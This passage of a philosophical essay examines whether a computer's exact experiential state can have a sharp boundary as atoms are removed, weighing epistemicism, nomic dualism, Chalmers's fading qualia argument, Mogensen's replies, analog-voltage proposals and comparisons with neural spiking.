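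Digital functionalists who adopt epistemicism can accept both the precision premise and borderline cases of implementation. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that if vague descriptions have exact limits, a precise term can apply to exactly the same things as a vague one. His point is about consciousness and brain activity, but it also applies to *M* and the computation it depends on. Both could end at the 8,739th removal, although "implements the computation" is vague and "is in *M*" isn't. The drawback is that nobody could establish that the two occur together in the machines in the middle of the series.

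Usage may be unable to fix a limit for *M*. Millions of speakers have applied "bald" to real heads, whereas "*M*" might get its meaning from one person who attends to an experience and thinks "exactly *this*", and nobody has ever applied it to a machine with a bit at 1.4 volts. That difference alone doesn't rule out a limit fixed by usage, because people also use "bald" without counting hairs. A more serious difficulty is that usage explains only which property a word stands for.

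Two communities could talk about experience in slightly different ways, so that "*M*" stands for a property the machine loses after 8,738 removals in one community, and for a property it loses after 9,986 in the other. After 9,000 removals, the machine is the same whichever community describes it, and so is whatever it is like to be that machine. A community's usage explains why its word stops applying after a particular removal, but it can't explain why an experience stops there.

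Some functionalists may accept this. They can say that there are thousands of slightly different properties, each with its own exact limit, and that usage happens to attach "*M*" to one of them. This explains the boundary without requiring a natural division. But the end of *M* would then matter as little as the single hair that separates a bald man from one who isn't. Pruss thinks *M* is exact because of what the experience is like, whatever words people have for it, and on these functionalists' view nothing that significant happens at the boundary.

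If attention attaches the word directly to a phenomenal property, as Goff believes, the limit depends on that property and how it is related to the machine's physical state, not on how people use the word. Epistemicists can still fairly say that our inability to find the limit is no evidence that it doesn't exist, but this doesn't explain why the limit is where it is.

### A threshold in a law of nature

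Functionalists who are also dualists have another explanation. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers proposes treating experience as a fundamental feature of the world, alongside mass, charge and space-time. New basic laws would then connect physical processes with experiences. He compares this to how nineteenth-century physicists added electric charge and electromagnetic forces to their list of basic things after failing to explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms. He also notes that physics doesn't explain why there is any matter at all, and nobody counts this against theories of matter.

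Chalmers remains a functionalist in one sense, but he thinks functional organisation fixes experience because of the laws of nature, not because experience is nothing more than organisation. Pruss calls such views "nomic functionalism" ("nomic" means "concerning laws") in a 2020 post titled *Nomic functionalism*.

A basic law could include a threshold. For instance, a machine might have the experience that belongs to a computation only if each of the machine's parts makes the right transition with a probability of at least 0.87. Nobody could explain the 0.87, but physicists can't explain the mass of the electron either. One such number could fix where *M* ends in every computer, regardless of the voltages its circuits use or the order in which its atoms are removed. The boundary would also be a natural division, because a law of nature would set it.

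The comparison with physical constants is limited, because a threshold turns a gradual change in one quantity into a jump in another, whereas making electrons slightly heavier would make atoms only slightly smaller. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) says that in all known fundamental laws, when one quantity depends on another continuous quantity, it does so continuously. He also expects the basic laws of consciousness to be simple and elegant, as physicists expect theirs to be. A rule about parts that are 87 per cent reliable is neither simple nor elegant.

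The wording of the law is another difficulty. Chalmers considers whether experience might accompany only information that is available for controlling a whole system's behaviour, but he thinks this idea is too vague and high-level to belong in a fundamental law. "Implements this computation" seems too vague and high-level as well. A dualist could replace it with an exact condition, but would have to choose from many.

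Chalmers doesn't use the reply that his dualism makes possible. He finds it odd that a system with *n* elements could lack consciousness while one with *n* + 1 elements had it, and he says any particular starting point seems arbitrary. He doesn't think the matter could be indeterminate either. Baldness can be indeterminate because it depends on more basic facts about hairs, but if experience is fundamental, it doesn't depend on anything more basic. He is drawn instead to the idea that even very simple systems, such as thermostats, have very simple experiences, though he is much less confident of this than of his dualism. If he is right, there may be no line between experience and its absence. *M* would still need a last state, because a thermostat isn't in *M*.

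### Who is allowed an arbitrary threshold

Pruss himself accepts an arbitrary-looking threshold in a later argument for dualism. In his post *Octopuses, aliens, squirrels and AI* (6 October 2025), he starts from the claims that octopuses, squirrels and technologically advanced aliens are conscious and that current large language models are not. He thinks a functionalism broad enough to include the animals and aliens would also include the language models, which probably have more sophisticated general intelligence than squirrels. Dualists can avoid this result by supposing that all and only intellectually sophisticated living things have souls.

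This requires a line between living and non-living things. Pruss says that dualists can suppose God or the laws of nature have "a seemingly arbitrary threshold of what life is". He doesn't think physicalists can do the same, because on their view life is very fuzzy, and consciousness shouldn't be.

His threshold is for life, not for *M*, but it is hard to see why arbitrary thresholds should be allowed only for life. If a law of nature can set an arbitrary boundary for living things, another law can set one for machines that implement a certain computation. By this standard, an arbitrary boundary is a problem only when nothing could have set it. The atom-removal argument would then count against physicalist functionalists but not dualist ones.

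Pruss has a separate reason for rejecting dualist functionalism. In the 2020 post, he argues that no known law makes a functional state bring about a non-functional one. Simulating heated water on a computer, for example, doesn't make any real water boil. He infers that probably no law makes a functional state bring about an experience. He is less sure of this step than of the rest of his argument, and he calls dualist functionalism a serious option for dualists. The inference is not very strong, because dualists already believe that the laws connecting matter and experience are unlike any others we know.

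Dualists also disagree about where to draw the line. Cutter conjectures in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis* that a soul is present whenever a physical system is fit to possess one. Very roughly, a system is fit if its structure allows it to cooperate with what the soul does. A computer might qualify without being alive. But fitness presumably comes in degrees, so Cutter would also need a threshold or some account of borderline cases.

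Physicalist functionalists have no such law to appeal to, because they think that being in *M* just is being in a certain functional state. They might reply that identities don't need explaining, just as nobody asks why water is H₂O once chemists have found that it is. But too many functional properties are candidates for being *M*. One requires the bit to be below 1.4 volts, another below 1.40016 volts. Even if *M* is one of these properties and needs no explanation for being itself, something should explain why our thoughts about *M* are about that property and not its neighbour. The explanation would have to come from usage or from a natural division.

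### Freezing and chance

Freezing is a natural division, though it doesn't always happen at the same temperature. William's comparison between freezing and the end of *M* is compatible with Pruss's answer that the physical state settles whether *M* occurs, because temperature is only part of a liquid's physical state. If two samples are at −0.5 °C and only one has frozen, their molecules are arranged differently. Similarly, other physical differences between two machines might explain why *M* ends at 1.3 volts in one and 1.5 in the other, but the boundary between complete physical states would still be exact. Freezing also changes how the molecules are ordered, which explains why we put a boundary there. Functionalists would need to find a comparable change at the end of *M*, and nothing like it happens to the stored bit at 1.4 volts.

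William replied to Pruss that a quantum state might determine only a limited number of outcomes, and that which one occurs might be random as far as we can know. A dualist could turn this into a law without a threshold, in which each physical state has some chance of producing *M* and that chance falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as the bit drifts. Every machine would be either definitely in *M* or definitely not, as the precision premise requires, and the only unexplained numbers would be those that set the curve's shape.

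Anyone who adopted a law of chance to remove the arbitrary line would have to give up digital functionalism, because two machines in exactly the same physical state could then have different experiences.

### Small jumps and large ones

*M* can end with only a slight change in experience. If one missing electron only makes a blue very slightly paler, few people will find this bizarre. The complaint about size is then weak, because a tiny physical difference produces a tiny difference in experience.

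It would still be unclear why the change came at the 8,739th removal. If the blue fades through many slightly paler shades, there are many small boundaries instead of one large one, and the position of each needs explaining.

Digital functionalists can't guarantee that the jump will be small, either. Suppose the brightness of the blue depends on a number from 0 to 255, stored in eight bits. The machine stores 200, which is 11001000 in binary. If the last bit flips from 0 to 1, the number becomes 201 and the blue hardly changes. If the first bit flips from 1 to 0, the number becomes 72 and the blue loses almost two-thirds of its brightness. So if there is an exact limit between 0 and 1, adding or removing a single electron at the first bit can produce a large change in experience.

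### Replacing neurons one at a time

Functionalists object to large jumps themselves when they argue with people who think that only biological brains are conscious. Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument, which he gives in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* and again in his book, depends on this objection. In Mogensen's version, a man called Dave is watching a loud and colourful basketball game. The argument goes as follows:

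1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly the same fine-grained functional organisation as Dave, has no experience because it is made of the wrong material.
2. Replace Dave's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly what the neurons did. The organisation never changes, and the last system in the series is a copy of Robot.
3. Dave's vivid experience must then either disappear suddenly or fade gradually along the way.
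4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can wipe out a whole field of experience. There would be a break in the laws of nature unlike any other, and its position would be entirely arbitrary.
5. If it fades, there is a system in the middle, Joe, who sees a tepid pink where Dave sees bright red and hears a distant rumble where Dave hears a roaring crowd. But Joe works exactly as Dave does, so he says and judges that everything is loud and bright. He is rational and conscious, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
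6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers offers this as an argument about what the laws of nature are likely to be, not as a proof. Step 4 is close to Pruss's arbitrariness premise, with neurons in place of atoms, and Chalmers even suggests replacing a few molecules at a time. He denies that this is a sorites argument, because he objects only to sudden *large* transitions, from rich experience to none. He wouldn't object in the same way to a slight change of shade.

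The functional organisation stays fixed from Dave to Robot, whereas in Pruss's sequence it lasts for a while and then breaks down. Chalmers thinks there is no mystery in experience fading when the system's functioning changes with it. People falling asleep don't go on believing they are wide awake, and dogs, whose colour experience is less rich than ours, are also worse at telling colours apart. A computer losing its atoms could likewise have a weaker experience and give weaker reports of it. He adds that a similar argument might show that systems with *similar* organisation to a conscious system are conscious too. If so, a rich experience probably wouldn't vanish at the first small fault, although *M* would end as soon as anything about the experience changed.

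So functionalists have some reason to treat the two cases differently, because a sudden loss of experience is harder to believe when the system keeps working exactly as before. But the drifting bit shows that function can also break down gradually. The machines just before and just after the end of *M* work almost identically. A functionalist who accepts an exact line between them will find it harder to dismiss an opponent who puts a line at, say, the 43-billionth neuron, about halfway through a human brain.

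### A cliff, and a fading pencil

Perhaps a sudden loss could follow a natural division. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that Chalmers falls into a "gradualist trap". Many systems spend most of their time near a stable state, and a tiny change in the underlying conditions can remove that state altogether. Mogensen reports their example. Let *H* be the vividness of a person's experience, and let *L* depend on the number of active neurons. Suppose that *H* changes over time according to

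d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

When *L* is above −0.25, *H* has a stable positive value, which shrinks as *L* falls, but only to about 0.71. Once *L* drops below −0.25, the only stable value left is 0, and *H* falls to it.

If experience worked like this, there would be an explanation for the end of vivid experience and a real division in the mathematics. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think vividness follows such an equation. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, and that without further assumptions we can't say whether it falls quickly or slowly. The set of stable values changes abruptly, but that doesn't mean vividness does. The example helps even less with *M*, because any drop in vividness ends *M*, and vividness is already dropping before *L* reaches −0.25.

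Mogensen offers epistemicists his own defence of sudden disappearance. He imagines someone writing a sentence about a person's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the page. The writing gets fainter, but it describes equally bright socks until there is no sentence left. Experiences also represent things, so perhaps the physical process that carries an experience can decay while the experience goes on presenting the world just as vividly. On this view, Joe isn't wrong about his colours, because he still sees bright red. Mogensen adds that when we try to attend to an experience, we usually end up attending to what it represents. If that stays the same, we shouldn't be surprised that Joe notices nothing.

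The comparison suits digital functionalism well, because the voltage can drift a long way while the bit remains a 0, and *M* can stay at full strength until the bit is lost. It is also a good answer to the complaint that one electron is too small a difference to matter, since nobody is puzzled when a slightly lighter stroke leaves no message. It explains less well why the boundary falls where it does. Whether a faint mark counts as a letter depends partly on our conventions for writing and on who is trying to read it, and *M* can't depend on either. Mogensen shows that a sudden loss would be intelligible, but he doesn't show how to find the stroke, or the electron, that makes the difference.

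### How vagueness helps the other side

In his main reply to Chalmers, which doesn't involve a sudden loss of experience, Mogensen supposes that Dave's experience is a certain pattern of activity across his whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because nobody can say exactly how much of a brain must consist of neurons. He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold bit by bit. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze statue of Aristotle, though there is definitely no bronze statue of anyone else.

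So it is indeterminate whether systems in the middle have Dave's vivid experience, and they definitely don't have any other. Joe is a borderline case of consciousness. He doesn't see tepid pink, so he isn't a conscious person who is wrong about his colours. If we reject epistemicism and treat borderline statements as neither true nor false, it is also never true of any particular neuron that replacing it ends the experience, so we avoid both of the outcomes Chalmers considers implausible.

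Choosing the order of replacement carefully seems to bring the problem back. Suppose surgeons first replace all and only the neurons that carry visual information. Joe might then definitely be conscious, with sounds and smells but no visual experience, while insisting that he can see the game. To rule this out, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. If the overall pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the whole experience, including what he sees. If it doesn't, he has none of it. At no stage does he have an experience like Dave's with the vision missing. (People who are blind because of brain damage are different, Mogensen says, because visual information is missing from the overall pattern too.)

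Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it, with some caveats. Some critics reject it because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be conscious by itself. As Mogensen points out, a person may not be able to report such activity, so these critics also have reason to doubt the assumption Chalmers needs for step 5, that people are usually right about their own experiences. There may be other grounds for rejecting holism, and Mogensen mentions an argument by Geoffrey Lee that doesn't depend on small regions being conscious.

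Functionalists who answer Pruss by saying that *M* has borderline cases can't then forbid biological theorists to use borderline consciousness against Chalmers. If it can be vague whether a machine is conscious because it is vague whether it implements a computation, it can also be vague whether Joe is conscious because it is vague whether he has a brain. Mogensen thinks that insisting that consciousness is precise comes close to begging the question against biological theories. Holism is a better target, because one can reject it without assuming that those theories are false.

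A functionalist could try to keep both arguments by allowing vagueness only about *which* experience a machine has. The machine that is borderline between blue and orange would then be a borderline case of *M* but definitely conscious. Joe couldn't be a borderline case of consciousness, so Mogensen's reply would fail. But this only partly answers Pruss, because when a bit determines whether the machine has *M* or no experience at all, the functionalist would still need a large, sharp boundary of the kind Chalmers rejects.

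Functionalists who accept borderline consciousness and can't refute holism may have to give up the Fading Qualia Argument. In the working-paper version of his article, Mogensen (2024) concludes that we should become less confident that systems made of very different materials from us could be conscious. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* supports that possibility with a different argument. It argues that sophisticated beings have probably arisen, or will arise, many times in the observable universe and in many materials, so it would be a suspicious coincidence if only those made of our material were conscious. This argument doesn't involve replacing neurons, so Mogensen's reply doesn't affect it. But it concludes only that many materials can support consciousness of some kind, which is weaker than the claim that two machines in the same computational state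 are in exactly the same phenomenal state.

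## Analog states as a way out, and the case of brains

Pruss himself proposes that functionalists solve the problem by making experience depend on analog states, meaning the actual values of quantities such as voltages. The slightest physical change can then alter the experience.

### An experience that changes with every electron

Suppose the brightness of a machine's blue depends on the voltage *V* of one wire. On a scale from 0 to 100, let

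*b*(*V*) = 100 × *V* ÷ 3.3.

If the wire starts at 0.1 volts, the brightness is about 3.030. Removing one electron raises the voltage by 0.16 millivolts, as in the earlier example, which raises the brightness to about 3.035. *M* includes the exact brightness, so this change ends *M*.

The formula could be different, as long as *b* is strictly increasing, which means that a higher voltage always gives a greater brightness. Write *Vₙ* for the voltage after *n* removals. Each removal raises the voltage, so

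*b*(*V*₀) < *b*(*V*₁) < *b*(*V*₂) < …

No two machines in the sequence have the same brightness, and only the intact machine is in *M*. If someone starts with atoms from the casing, *M* may last through trillions of removals, but its end is easy to explain, because it comes with the first removal that changes the voltage.

The straight-line formula has an awkward consequence, however. At 0.1 volts and at 0.7 volts the wire stores a 0, and the next gate responds to both in almost the same way. Yet the brightness would be 3 in one case and 21 in the other, and the machine would describe both blues identically. A functionalist could avoid this with an S-shaped curve that is almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle, such as

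*b*(*V*) = 100 ÷ (1 + *e*^((1.4 − *V*)/0.05)).

| Voltage | Brightness on the straight line | Brightness on the S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 V | 3.0 | 0.0000000005 |
| 0.7 V | 21.2 | 0.00008 |
| 1.4 V | 42.4 | 50 |
| 2.1 V | 63.6 | 99.9999 |

This curve is also strictly increasing, so *M* still ends at the first removal. No single electron changes the brightness by more than about 0.08, so there are none of the large jumps that digital functionalists have to allow. Digital functionalism would then be very nearly true, since all voltages that count as a 0 give almost the same experience.

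But the numbers 1.4 and 0.05 need an explanation. When discussing the idea that consciousness declines with reliability, Pruss himself complained that choosing a function seems as arbitrary as choosing a cut-off. Here, every strictly increasing function puts the end of *M* in the same place, but the choice of function still affects what the machine experiences at 1.3 volts, and his proposal gives no way to choose.

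### What "analog" means

Pruss thinks a laptop could still be conscious through its voltages, because all computers are ultimately analog, at least above the quantum level. However, a machine can have analog states in this sense without being an analog computer.

Many people take "analog" to mean continuous and "digital" to mean discrete. Lewis, in *Analog and Digital*, objected to Nelson Goodman's version of this view because it classifies some analog representations as digital. Maley (2009), in *Analog and Digital, Continuous and Discrete*, argued that the distinction between continuous and discrete doesn't fit the way cognitive scientists use representations. Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, adds that some historical analog computers worked in discrete steps. He considers a representation analog when one magnitude stands for another and rises or falls with it.

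Arvan and Maley (2022), in *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, use fuel gauges as an example. A needle that sinks as the tank empties is analog. So is a bar of lit segments that shortens as the fuel runs out, even though it changes in steps. A display that shows "6.5" is digital, because the numerals don't shrink as the fuel runs out.

Pruss needs the experience to differ whenever the voltage differs, and analog representation in Maley's sense doesn't guarantee that. If a 50-litre tank has a gauge with ten segments, losing a spoonful of petrol usually doesn't change the reading. Similarly, a chip could store a brightness of six by setting six bits to 1, instead of storing the binary number 0110. This would be an analog representation, because the number of 1s would rise and fall with the brightness, but each bit could still lose thousands of electrons without changing. Continuity doesn't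 guarantee it either, since a continuous function can be flat over a range of voltages.

An ordinary laptop has the opposite problem, because its voltages vary finely but the fine differences don't represent anything. For example, 0.1 volts and 0.4 volts both stand for 0, and the next gate removes most of the difference when it restores the signal. If the laptop's experience depended on that difference, it would depend on something with almost no role in the laptop's processing, which looks more like the identity theory than functionalism. Pruss's proposal suits a functionalist better when a machine uses its exact voltages, for instance by representing two numbers as voltages and adding them.

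### One program, two machines

Two chips from the same production line differ slightly in every transistor, so they would almost never have exactly the same experience while running the same program. They could still match by coincidence. If brightness depended on the sum of two voltages, for example, a machine with 1.0 and 1.2 volts would match one with 1.1 and 1.1. But every atom removal would still raise the sum and end *M*.

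Functionalists can probably give up exact matches. They would still have the principle that similar organisation brings similar experience, which is enough for many claims about digital minds. *Digital people*, for example, examines Holden Karnofsky's claim that sufficiently detailed and accurate simulations of humans would be conscious to the same degree as humans. That could be true even if a simulated person saw a slightly different blue.

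IanS's claim that inverting the logic levels wouldn't change a computer's experiences is harder to accommodate. If brightness rises with voltage, the inverted machine would experience bright blue wherever the ordinary machine experienced dark blue.

A version of Chalmers's "dancing qualia" argument shows why functionalists would object. *Can artificial intelligence be conscious* describes switching a person back and forth between ordinary neurons and digital ones that work the same way. If the two materials produced different experiences, the person's experience would change dramatically, but they would never notice or report it. A computer could likewise have an ordinary and an inverted set of circuits, with a switch between them. Its experience of blue would go from dark to bright and back, but it would keep reporting that nothing had changed.

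Pruss could answer by measuring the voltage relative to the machine's own 0s and 1s. Let *V*₀ and *V*₁ be the voltages at which a memory cell stably holds a 0 and a 1, and let experience depend on

*u* = (*V* − *V*₀) ÷ (*V*₁ − *V*₀).

In an ordinary cell with *V*₀ = 0 and *V*₁ = 3.3, a voltage of 0.33 gives *u* = 0.1. In an inverted cell with *V*₀ = 3.3 and *V*₁ = 0, a voltage of 2.97 also gives *u* = 0.1, so the two machines have the same experience. Removing an electron still changes *u*. This keeps what IanS wants without returning to a digital theory, but it makes experience depend on the cell's two stable voltages, even though the cell may be at neither.

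### Heat

Electrons in a warm wire are always moving about, so the voltage changes without anyone removing anything. The average energy of this thermal noise gives the typical size of the fluctuation:

½*C* × (voltage)² = ½*kT*, so the voltage is √(*kT* ÷ *C*).

Here *C* is the capacitance, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. For the assumed capacitance of 1 femtofarad at room temperature, the result is about 2 millivolts, or 13 electrons. (The earlier examples assumed 10 millivolts of noise, but heat is only one source.)

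On the analog proposal, the machine's experience would therefore flicker. If the wire connects to the rest of the circuit through a resistance of 10,000 ohms, each fluctuation lasts roughly ten trillionths of a second, so *M* would end long before anyone could remove an atom.

The flicker would also make exact matches between machines extremely rare. If the charge on one wire varies randomly by about 13 electrons, two otherwise identical machines have the same charge on that wire about one time in 45. If the experience depends separately on a hundred such wires, the chance of an exact match is about one in 10¹⁶⁵.

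Most of these changes would be too small to notice. Displays commonly use 256 levels of brightness, and neighbouring levels are hard to tell apart. Dividing the 3.3-volt range into 256 levels puts about 81 electrons between neighbouring levels, so thermal noise moves the brightness by about a sixth of a level. The puzzle about the row of coloured patches suggested that a person can move between exact experiences without noticing, so an unnoticed flicker isn't absurd.

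A functionalist who wants to avoid the flicker could make experience depend on the average voltage over, say, a tenth of a second. Averaging would reduce the noise to about 0.00003 millivolts, several thousand times less than the effect of a single electron that stays missing. But the functionalist would then have to explain why the average covers a tenth of a second and not slightly more or less. Even the average would almost never be exactly the same twice.

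If so, when people say they had the same experience for a whole minute, they can only mean approximately the same experience. Pruss already accepts that approximate sameness can be vague. His proposal preserves the precision premise, but it makes *M* a state that hardly anything stays in for long, and the sameness people normally talk about is still vague.

### Where experience stops altogether

Even if *M* ends at the first removal, we still don't know when the machine stops having any experience. A computer with one atom left has no meaningful voltages, so its last experience presumably ends somewhere before that point. If it can't be vague whether a machine is conscious, this boundary is sharp too, and Pruss's question about an arbitrary location applies again.

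The experience might fade to zero as atoms are removed. This avoids a large jump, but there must still be a point where the intensity reaches zero. If that point were a particular number of atoms, nobody would know why it was that number. A better candidate is the point at which a memory cell's loop gain falls to 1 and its two stable voltages merge. If the intensity of an experience depended on the difference between those voltages, it would reach zero exactly there, and it would already be extremely faint in a cell too weak to keep its bit. But nobody has given an independent reason to think that intensity depends on this difference.

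Panpsychists avoid the boundary differently. If even an electron has some very simple form of experience, then removing atoms from a machine leaves some experience as long as anything remains. They still have to say when simple experiences combine into one like ours.

### Redness at five volts

Arvan and Maley argue that if panpsychism is true, digital machines may be incapable of coherent experience. They mean the common version, constitutive micropsychism, which holds that our experiences are made up of simpler experiential qualities at the level of fundamental physics.

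Arvan and Maley start with cases such as hearing. As a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster, and the sound seems louder to the listener. The stimulus, the brain's representation and the experience all increase together. If qualities belong to physical magnitudes, the brain must combine those magnitudes into a coherent experience, and Arvan and Maley don't claim to know how.

A digital computer doesn't use magnitudes in this way. Suppose five volts comes with redness and zero volts with greenness, and the string 10101011111 stands for a particular shade of blue. A machine that stores all the digits at once would experience a cluster of eight reds and three greens, while one that processes them in turn would experience flashes of red and green. Neither would see blue, even if it reported seeing blue. Arvan and Maley compare such an experience to static on an old television.

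More voltage levels wouldn't help. A decimal machine might store 828 as eight volts, two volts and eight volts, but eight volts would stand for eight hundred in the first place and eight in the last. Designers can also choose the voltages freely, so a machine with four digits could use zero, one, two and three volts, or minus two, four, one and seven. IanS concludes from this freedom that voltages don't matter to experience. Arvan and Maley conclude that, if panpsychism is true, a digital machine's experience would match what it represents only by luck.

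This gives functionalists little reason to adopt Pruss's proposal. Arvan and Maley acknowledge that functionalism gives no similar grounds for doubt, because a digital computer could in principle simulate any analog function the brain carries out. Their conclusion assumes panpsychism, and their claims about brains and experience are tentative. In a popular version for the Templeton Foundation, Arvan argues more directly against functionalism and says that being a digital person is probably like nothing, or like static. He admits that functionalism may still be true, and recommends treating digital beings that appear to have experiences as though they could have them.

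Some readers of a related forum post by Arvan weren't persuaded. One commenter noted that we see films and screens as continuous although they consist of separate frames and pixels. As the commenter recognised, the academic paper doesn't require analog representations to be continuous, so this is a weak objection to it. The commenter's better objection was that, by Maley's definition, storing six as six 1s is analog and storing it in binary is digital, so the choice could change a machine's experience even if the machine worked the same way in both cases. Only someone who already believes in laws connecting tiny physical magnitudes with experience has a reason to accept that.

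Another commenter pointed out that people with cochlear implants are conscious although part of their hearing is digital. A panpsychist can reply that the implant only sends signals to nerve cells, and that the brain does the combining. Others said that people could use analog computers to create artificial minds, and that transistors are as analog as neurons if one looks at the flow of electrons. Pruss says much the same about computers in general, but Arvan and Maley could answer that the flow of electrons in a digital transistor doesn't rise and fall with anything the machine represents.

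### Spikes, voltages and timing

Pruss's argument is a problem for digital functionalism in particular only if brains differ from digital computers. Neurons send most of their long-distance signals as spikes, brief electrical pulses that a cell either fires or doesn't, which looks like a 1 or a 0. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* points out that the nervous system can be digital in one sense and analog in another, because single spikes are all-or-none while a neuron's firing rate can rise and fall with what it encodes. *Toward Analog Neural Computation* (2018) reviews evidence against inferring from all-or-none spikes that the brain is a digital computer.

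Many neurons don't spike at all. According to *Rate vs. timing*, Brette's blog series on how neurons carry information, most cells in the retina affect one another through graded potentials, which are voltages that can take intermediate values. Only the cells that send signals a long way convert them into spikes. The conversion loses some information, but without it no signal would get through. Digital circuits also give up fine differences so that signals survive being passed along. In *Rate vs. timing (XVII) Analog vs. digital*, Brette adds that some neurons are joined directly, so their voltages influence each other, and that the exact shape of a spike can affect the cells that receive it.

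A rough calculation shows how much depends on which of these features matter to experience. Assume a neuron has a capacitance of 100 picofarads, a hundred thousand times that of the wire in the earlier example. Removing one singly charged positive ion from inside it lowers its voltage by about 1.6 billionths of a volt. Suppose the voltage is rising towards the firing threshold by 1 millivolt per millisecond, and would pass the threshold by 1 millivolt if no ion were removed.

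| What the experience depends on | Effect of removing one ion | When *M* ends |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the neuron fires | Almost always none | After roughly 625,000 removals |
| The exact time of the spike | The spike comes about 1.6 nanoseconds later | At the first removal |
| The exact voltage | The voltage falls by about 1.6 nanovolts | At the first removal |

If experience depends on whether neurons fire, a brain has the same problem as a digital computer. Hundreds of thousands of ions could be removed without changing the experience, and then removing one more would end it. It would be hard to justify putting the boundary at that exact ion, since firing depends on a continuous process in the membrane, and heat alone shifts the cell's charge by about 4,000 ions. Basing experience on the number of spikes instead doesn't help, because that number is whole and usually stays the same when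 an ion is removed.

The problem would then extend well beyond functionalism. An identity theorist who says that pain is the firing of C-fibres also needs to say which removal stops a fibre from firing. Arvan and Maley quote a similar commitment from integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of causal organisation. If that organisation is strongest at a coarse level of description, finer differences between neural states don't affect the experience. But the theory has a rule for choosing the level, so it may have an exact answer where the others don't. Dualists would need laws that connect experiences with firing and also specify where firing ends.

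People have experiences, so nobody can solve the problem for brains by denying that the sequence starts with *M*. If a brain's experience can survive the loss of an atom, then either *M* has borderline cases or it ends at a point that looks arbitrary. A digital functionalist can apply whichever answer is right for brains to computers. This wouldn't show that computers can have experiences, but Pruss's argument would no longer give a special reason to doubt it.

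If experience depends instead on exact voltages or spike times, brains avoid the late boundary but digital functionalism doesn't. This is possible, since evidence about graded potentials shows that finer physical differences can affect how neurons respond. But that evidence falls well short of establishing that the loss of one ion changes what a person's experience is like. Asking the person wouldn't help, because they would almost certainly report the same blue either way.
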